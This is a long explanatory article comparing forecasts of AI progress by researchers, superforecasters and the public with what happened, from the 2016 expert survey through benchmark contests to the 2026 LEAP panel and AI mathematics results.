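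The experts were less successful at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore judged that AI had reached four of the eight milestones to which they gave at least a 50% chance, and six of the 24 to which they gave less. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be reached could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215. The experts did have some idea of the order, because their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones. But they overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in writing text and code. Their forecast of the total was accurate partly because these errors offset each other.

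Levermore lists several reasons for caution:

- He had to decide whether AI had reached each milestone, and his 90% range for the total runs from 7 to 15.
- He counted only public results. Laboratories may have done more in private, or never tried. The experts gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at the video game Angry Birds within six years, and it may have failed to do so because no major laboratory made a serious attempt.
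- He did not fit a full curve to each forecast. If the experts gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten, he scored them as saying 10%, which makes them look worse than they were.
- Accuracy over six years may say little about accuracy over forty.

With so few questions, a single ruling can noticeably change the Brier score. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, a task for which he scored the forecast as 10%. Reversing that decision would raise the Brier score by 0.025, to about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question.

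### Milestones that arrived early

Forecasts in the later surveys were less accurate. In the summer of 2022, respondents still gave future dates for several tasks that, by Levermore's count, AI could already do. They also gave dates about five years away for other tasks that ChatGPT could do when it was released that November. Since "feasible" means that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, the correct answer for those tasks was zero years. Many respondents evidently did not know the state of the art outside their own specialities.

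In 2023, respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The exceptions included producing publishable theorems and solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which they expected around 2050, about twenty years after AI could write a bestselling novel. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported. The date by which respondents had given AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem was therefore more than twenty years too late.

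Respondents in 2016 had been just as cautious about mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates, by 2051, and of generating and proving theorems worthy of top journals by 2066. But they also gave AI a 10% chance of producing such theorems by 2026. An event happening by its 10% date doesn't show that the forecast was wrong unless many other events also happen by theirs.

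A full recount would now be a much better test than the one in 2023. By August 2026, ten years after the first survey, the 50% date had passed for 28 of its 32 tasks, and the 90% date had passed for nine. The minimum probabilities implied by those answers add up to about 18 tasks that should be feasible by now. Levermore allowed a year to build each system, and on that basis the fair time to count is the summer of 2027. Of the nine tasks whose 90% dates have passed, five were still unmet in 2023: telephone banking, folding laundry, StarCraft, Angry Birds, and mastering Atari games after twenty minutes of play. If most of those five are still unmet in 2027, the researchers were overconfident about them, even if AI has done well on other tasks.

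### Who does not answer

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not take part, and their views might differ from the participants'. AI Impacts replies that its response rate was normal. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate is around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, about as many as were invited in 2023. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

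AI Impacts also tried to prevent the bias by paying respondents $50, sending many reminders, and describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, so few could have quit because the questions annoyed them. Only 73% finished the 2022 survey, which makes the comparison between the two years a little less reliable.

AI Impacts looked up details of many people who did not respond to its 2023 survey. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than other respondents. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the combined date slightly earlier.

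These checks cannot detect whether respondents and non-respondents of the same sex, education and workplace hold different opinions. Someone who finds the whole subject silly may be less likely to spend 15 minutes on the survey. The most direct test that AI Impacts describes looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This suggests that interest in the subject did not skew the risk figure, but it does not test the dates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of such machines, so enthusiasts cannot have dominated the sample. Wording alone doubled the predicted wait among people who did respond, so non-response would have to be severe to distort the results as much.

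### Whether building AI helps in forecasting it

Another objection is that AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in predicting it. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They cite evidence that specialists often forecast poorly in their own fields, and note that the respondents disagree so widely that most of their forecasts must be very inaccurate.

They give two reasons for asking researchers anyway. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are among the people best placed to guess, and the average of many inaccurate guesses can be quite accurate. But averaging does not remove errors that respondents share, and the effects of wording show that they share some large ones. The early arrival of AI mathematics is further evidence of shared errors, because the combined forecast was wrong as well as the individual ones.

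AI Impacts adds that governments have to guess what a technology will do when they decide whether to regulate it or speed up its development. Surveying thousands of researchers may produce better guesses than relying on the unstated assumptions of a few officials. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but AI Impacts says the results should be treated as rough estimates.

The best evidence that researchers have any skill is Levermore's score for the 2016 survey. He had no forecasts of the same milestones from other people to compare it with, so the score cannot show whether AI researchers predict AI better than professional forecasters or an attentive member of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel avoids this problem by asking experts and superforecasters the same questions.

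## Forecasting contests scored on AI benchmarks

In a contest, AI researchers and other forecasters answer the same questions by the same deadline, so their accuracy can be compared. Three contests since 2021 have asked for predictions of AI benchmark scores. In the 2021 and 2022 contests, forecasters badly underestimated how quickly language models would improve, most of all at mathematics. In a survey about 2025, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual scores, but respondents expected AI companies to earn only about half of their actual revenue.

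### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. He recruited 60 to 70 professional forecasters through Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution for every score. The prize fund was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per forecaster per question.

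Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH uses mathematics competition problems, and MMLU uses multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. Of the other two, one tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether it can still recognise images altered to mislead it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
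| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals, while progress on altered images was slower than expected. If the four questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would see two or more results fall outside their 90% intervals only about 5% of the time.

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%, and they expected 52% in 2025, but AI systems made almost four years of expected progress in less than one. But the record came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day of the deadline. If Google had announced it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

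The forecasters may have done a poor job, as the prizes were small and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express. But others also underestimated progress on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had put less than a 5% chance on a score that high. He thought a better interface would probably not have fixed his forecast. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group could enter any distribution it liked, but it gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

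In July 2022 Steinhardt published his forecasts for June 2023, and he later compared them with those of Metaculus and Hypermind users. AI systems reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, but both results fell well inside his distributions. The combined Metaculus forecast was slightly better than his. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they had considered likely. Their July 2022 median for MMLU was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated could already be reached by combining the strengths of two existing models.

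Sarma and colleagues take these results as evidence that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence is thin because both questions largely depended on how good one new model would be. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of it with further training in mathematics set the MATH record. One forecaster skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before OpenAI published it.

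The good result for Metaculus may not generalise either. In a separate contest on AI progress, its combined forecast only narrowly beat chance and did worse than on the site's other numerical questions, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Some of the contest's questions had little to do with AI capabilities, such as one about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

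### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much larger. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow specialists, and then joined mixed groups. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

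By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of these were about AI performance on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Brier score calculated by treating each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

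| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Domain experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

For the olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, which makes the groups look more alike than they were. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the logarithmic score reflects this better (3.8 for superforecasters and 2.5 for experts). The experts' forecast of 43.5% on QuALITY was hardly a mistake, because an event with that probability happens nearly half the time.

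How strongly these results favour the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would make all four happening about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts would. If they amount to a single surprise about language models, the ratio is only about three.

Some of the experts' advantage may also have come from learning about new results sooner. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering, but many of them had apparently not noticed. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress, but the superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low.

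#### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The experts' advantage on AI did not hold across all questions, where superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

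The questions about climate technology suggest one reason why the experts' lead on AI did not carry over. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made them more accurate. Their better forecasts about AI may therefore come partly from a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field, as well as from knowledge of the subject.

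#### Simple rules against human judgement

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting that each quantity would stay at its latest value and the other extending the quantity's recent trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

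The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can rise quickly. In August 2021, a no-change rule would have predicted 6.9% for MATH in 2022, even further from the result than the Hypermind forecast. Extending the trend would also have been hard, because researchers had tested only a few models on the new benchmark.

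#### Short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs

Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about long-term risk, perhaps because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the next few years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. The researchers suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong.

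Questions that resolve in 2030 may better distinguish the accuracy of superforecasters from that of domain experts. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by then, while domain experts gave 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, collected forecasts for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, all of which were optional. The organisers gave respondents background and the latest scores for each benchmark, and ranked respondents on a public leaderboard after the questions resolved.

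The 421 respondents mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They had much closer ties to AI than the Hypermind forecasters but were not senior researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

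Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. A little over a third did so, and the last column of the table shows how often their ranges contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
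| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

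Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the share that should have. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the figure for that benchmark may be a little out of date.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate on Cybench. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because evidence of hacking ability would bring unwelcome scrutiny. The organisers also contributed to the error by telling respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model.

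Respondents predicted a higher top score on SWE-bench Verified than the 81% that AI systems reached. They reasoned that companies were competing hard on the benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once AI systems have solved about half of the problems. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why the top score wasn't higher.

RE-Bench is harder to interpret. A score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The final score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was less accurate than it looks.

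#### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The revenue question concerned annualised revenue, which is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead, which would be lower at a fast-growing company. But only two of the 33 written explanations clearly referred to total revenue, while nine clearly referred to the annualised figure.

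Respondents also started from a figure that was too low. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on an estimate of OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about half of the miss in proportional terms.

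The other half came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, in line with earlier years, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI observes that these respondents probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet still underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

#### Why benchmarks were easier to forecast than effects

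Respondents had better data on benchmarks because they could look up past scores, and they knew that AI companies were training models to raise those scores. Percentage scores also can't exceed 100%, which limits how much a forecast can underestimate them, while revenue has no such limit. AI specialists know more about models than about customers or voters, and the effects of AI depend on what those people do.

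Respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so a general tendency to exaggerate AI's importance cannot explain both errors. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make technology a major political issue within the year. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose a small round number such as 1% or 2%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Epoch AI, all three happened, so the average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. However, OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues initially said they would not be able to settle the weapons question. Without that question, the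 average is 0.14. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its ratings, which left a fourth question unresolved.

### Why the forecasts for 2025 were closer

The shorter forecasting range explains only part of the improvement. The 2022 tournament asked about results two or more years away, while the 2025 survey looked about one year ahead. But the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest badly missed the MATH result when it was less than eleven months away.

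Self-selection may have mattered more. People who follow AI closely chose to take part in the 2025 survey, and most of them expected rapid progress. Such a group can forecast accurately in a fast year without special skill. But the respondents who expected HLMI soonest were not the most accurate, as they should have been if self-selection were the main reason for the group's accuracy.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland settled the survey's questions and chose its scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous.

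The best evidence about what changed comes from comparing forecasts made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2% and already higher than the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percentage points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward. The combined forecast of 40% was almost exactly right mainly because it fell between the two.

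About two-thirds of respondents answered after the announcement. If the survey had closed in early December, its FrontierMath forecast would have been almost as inaccurate as the Hypermind forecast for MATH, even though its participants were better informed. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered before and after the announcement. Still, the superforecasters of 2022 likewise failed to foresee a sudden jump in MATH scores, then raised their forecasts substantially after Minerva.

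By the end of 2024, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld had longer records of results than MATH had in 2021 or FrontierMath had before o3, so forecasters had a trend to extend. MATH and FrontierMath were new benchmarks with very low scores, and forecasters had little idea how quickly those scores would rise.

Even with a longer record, forecasters have to choose which trend to extend. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Two years later, it will reach 12% if it keeps gaining two percentage points every six months, or 64% if it keeps doubling. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says his 2025 forecasts were too low partly because he had treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. He had also placed many of them halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the slower trend before it, but the faster trend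 continued.

Sarma and colleagues recommend holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and keeping a running record of how researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets perform. The record would have to cover several jumps like those of Minerva and o3 to show who forecasts such jumps well.

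## What experts expected of 2026 and what happened

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, is the closest thing to the running record that Sarma and colleagues recommend. In 2026, AI advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than the panel's median expert had predicted, but driverless taxis are spreading more slowly than the median expert predicted.

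### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

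The Forecasting Research Institute sends out a new survey every month and plans to continue until 2028. Each survey has a theme, and some cover topics well beyond AI's abilities. In one, experts put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In another, most groups expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat until 2040 however fast AI advances, as the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports.

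The institute settles most questions with outside data, such as benchmark results or government employment figures. If the data are missing, it asks at least three experts from outside the panel. Other questions depend on the panel's own opinion in a future year. The institute will never settle the question about where AI will rank on a scale of technological importance, because it considers the answer subjective.

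In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each description, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues originally mistakenly reported these figures as the chances that each scenario would come closest to reality.

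Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will be elected. Likewise, a panellist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while thinking it almost impossible that most would. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording.

The share of votes a panellist expects rapid progress to receive would equal the probability they assign to it only if the panel voted unanimously in 2030, making the share either 0% or 100%. But the scenario descriptions cover novels, taxis, plumbing and cancer cures, so panellists will probably disagree about which fits best. The 23% is therefore a poor measure of how likely experts think rapid progress is.

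### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics, the Millennium Prize Problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving it by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving a chance of 50% or more and another quarter giving 10% or less.

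Within fifteen months, AI had helped solve two of the six remaining problems and half of a third. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). On 20 November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

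In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In their assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. The proof covers only half of the prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

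The most famous of these results also came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and did not write a conventional paper.

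A day later the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library declared the proof correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, gives their reasons. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs had checked the proof.

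#### Whether the forecast has come true

AI has substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem in the ordinary sense of the words, but not yet under the panel's rules. Murphy and colleagues resolve the question as "no" unless there are "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found", where CMI is the Clay Mathematics Institute. The solution must also come from AI or from people who testify to substantial AI assistance. Assistance counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". On 25 November the proof was still awaiting the institute's recognition, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

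Recognition of a solution could take years. The Clay institute's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The one earlier prize took seven years from publication to recognition. Because of these rules, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also co-wrote the panel's white paper, gave only a 2% chance for 2027, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

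On Mayland's reading, a proof from November 2026 is too late for the 2027 deadline. To meet the 2030 deadline, somebody must publish a suitable version by the end of 2028. That may be difficult. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

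But the panel's wording doesn't mention the prize or the two-year wait. If the Clay institute simply announced in 2027 that a solution existed, the organisers could reasonably resolve the question as "yes". The table shows how much depends on their ruling.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Mayland | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
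| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the median expert will get an almost perfect score on it, even though AI did what most experts had thought unlikely. Mayland will score even better, although he expected faster progress than the other panellists did and his forecast for 2030 was twice theirs.

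A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), is stricter because it requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median prediction of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof probably won't settle that question, since he worked on it with Claude.

#### Which arguments held up

The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their scores. Many sceptics pointed to the Clay institute's slow procedures, and so far they have been right. Others argued that AI couldn't do the work. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Several thought AI would need entirely new architectures. These arguments about AI's abilities failed within about a year, and Claude is a language model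 of the kind these panellists doubted.

The optimists stressed that computers can check mathematics and that language models could work with tools such as Lean. The Riemann proof fits that description closely. Many optimists also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, released a solution about twenty months after he spoke, slightly later than he had predicted.

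The panel's other mathematics forecast also looks low now. In the summer of 2025, when the best score on FrontierMath was 19%, the median expert expected it to reach 75% by 2030. By the end of 2025 the best score was about 41%, so about two-fifths of the expected gain had come in roughly half a year.

AI solved many other problems in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which are often easier to check than to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

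These results are too numerous to be a fluke, but a few new models produced most of them, so they amount to far fewer than 32 separate tests of the forecasters. The researchers surveyed in 2023 also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

### Programming

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% expected for 2030 by the time the institute published the results.

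The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. As a reader of the institute's report pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, and the experts' 14% meant about two. Before GPT-5.2, four models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. Still, the institute will resolve the 2026 question at 33% or higher, more than double the median forecast.

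The panel also forecast AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

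On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year. In 18 days the record had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected over more than eight months. Anthropic had almost certainly trained the model before the survey opened, because METR tested it so soon afterwards. Panellists were therefore partly guessing at an unpublished result that already existed in some form.

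Their longer forecast is harder to defend because it implies a sharp slowdown after 2026. The experts' 2026 forecast implied that the 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave only a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 would take only one doubling about every three and a quarter years. At the pace experts expected for 2026, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

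The experts' two forecasts together imply that progress would slow to less than a quarter of its previous speed almost immediately. Experts may have had good reasons to expect some slowdown, such as limits on computing power. Superforecasters expected a milder slowdown and gave 2028 as their date, while the public's median date was 2037.

### Tasks outside mathematics and code

In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI timelines, predicted what AI would be able to do in five areas by the end of the year. For each area, she named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do and a harder one that she put at about 20%. She published interim results on 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

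| Area | Easier task (80%) | By August | Harder task (20%) | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player with 50 hours' experience | Not done |
| Event planning | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a reasonably coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-standard film of more than ten minutes | Not done |
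| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference would accept | Arguably done |

AI was furthest ahead of Cotra's predictions in mathematics. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. AI was slightly ahead in games and roughly on track in event planning and video. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

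That estimate depends on some generous grading. Cotra's probabilities add up to five tasks by the end of December, so a steady pace would have produced three by mid-August. AI had done four by then if the probable and arguable cases count, and two if only the undisputed ones do. Cotra also graded her own predictions, with help from two AI models that disagreed about the birthday party.

The birthday party shows why such judgements are hard. AI could apparently do each part of the job, from writing invitations to ordering the cake, but Cotra knew of no public example of it doing the whole thing. Somebody might be able to build a system that could, but with more money and effort than a children's party is worth. The wedding was a clearer case, because she expected the AI's unreliability and poor judgement to matter much more in a project of that size.

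Several people told Cotra that AI agents could not yet explain their research well enough to write the mathematics paper by themselves, even when the results were good. The unreadable version of the Riemann proof three months later had the same weakness. AI had become very good at producing arguments that a computer could check but was still poor at explaining them to people.

Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, and she admits that such tasks are also easier for AI. So her overall figure probably overstates progress on ordinary work, much of which is hard to specify.

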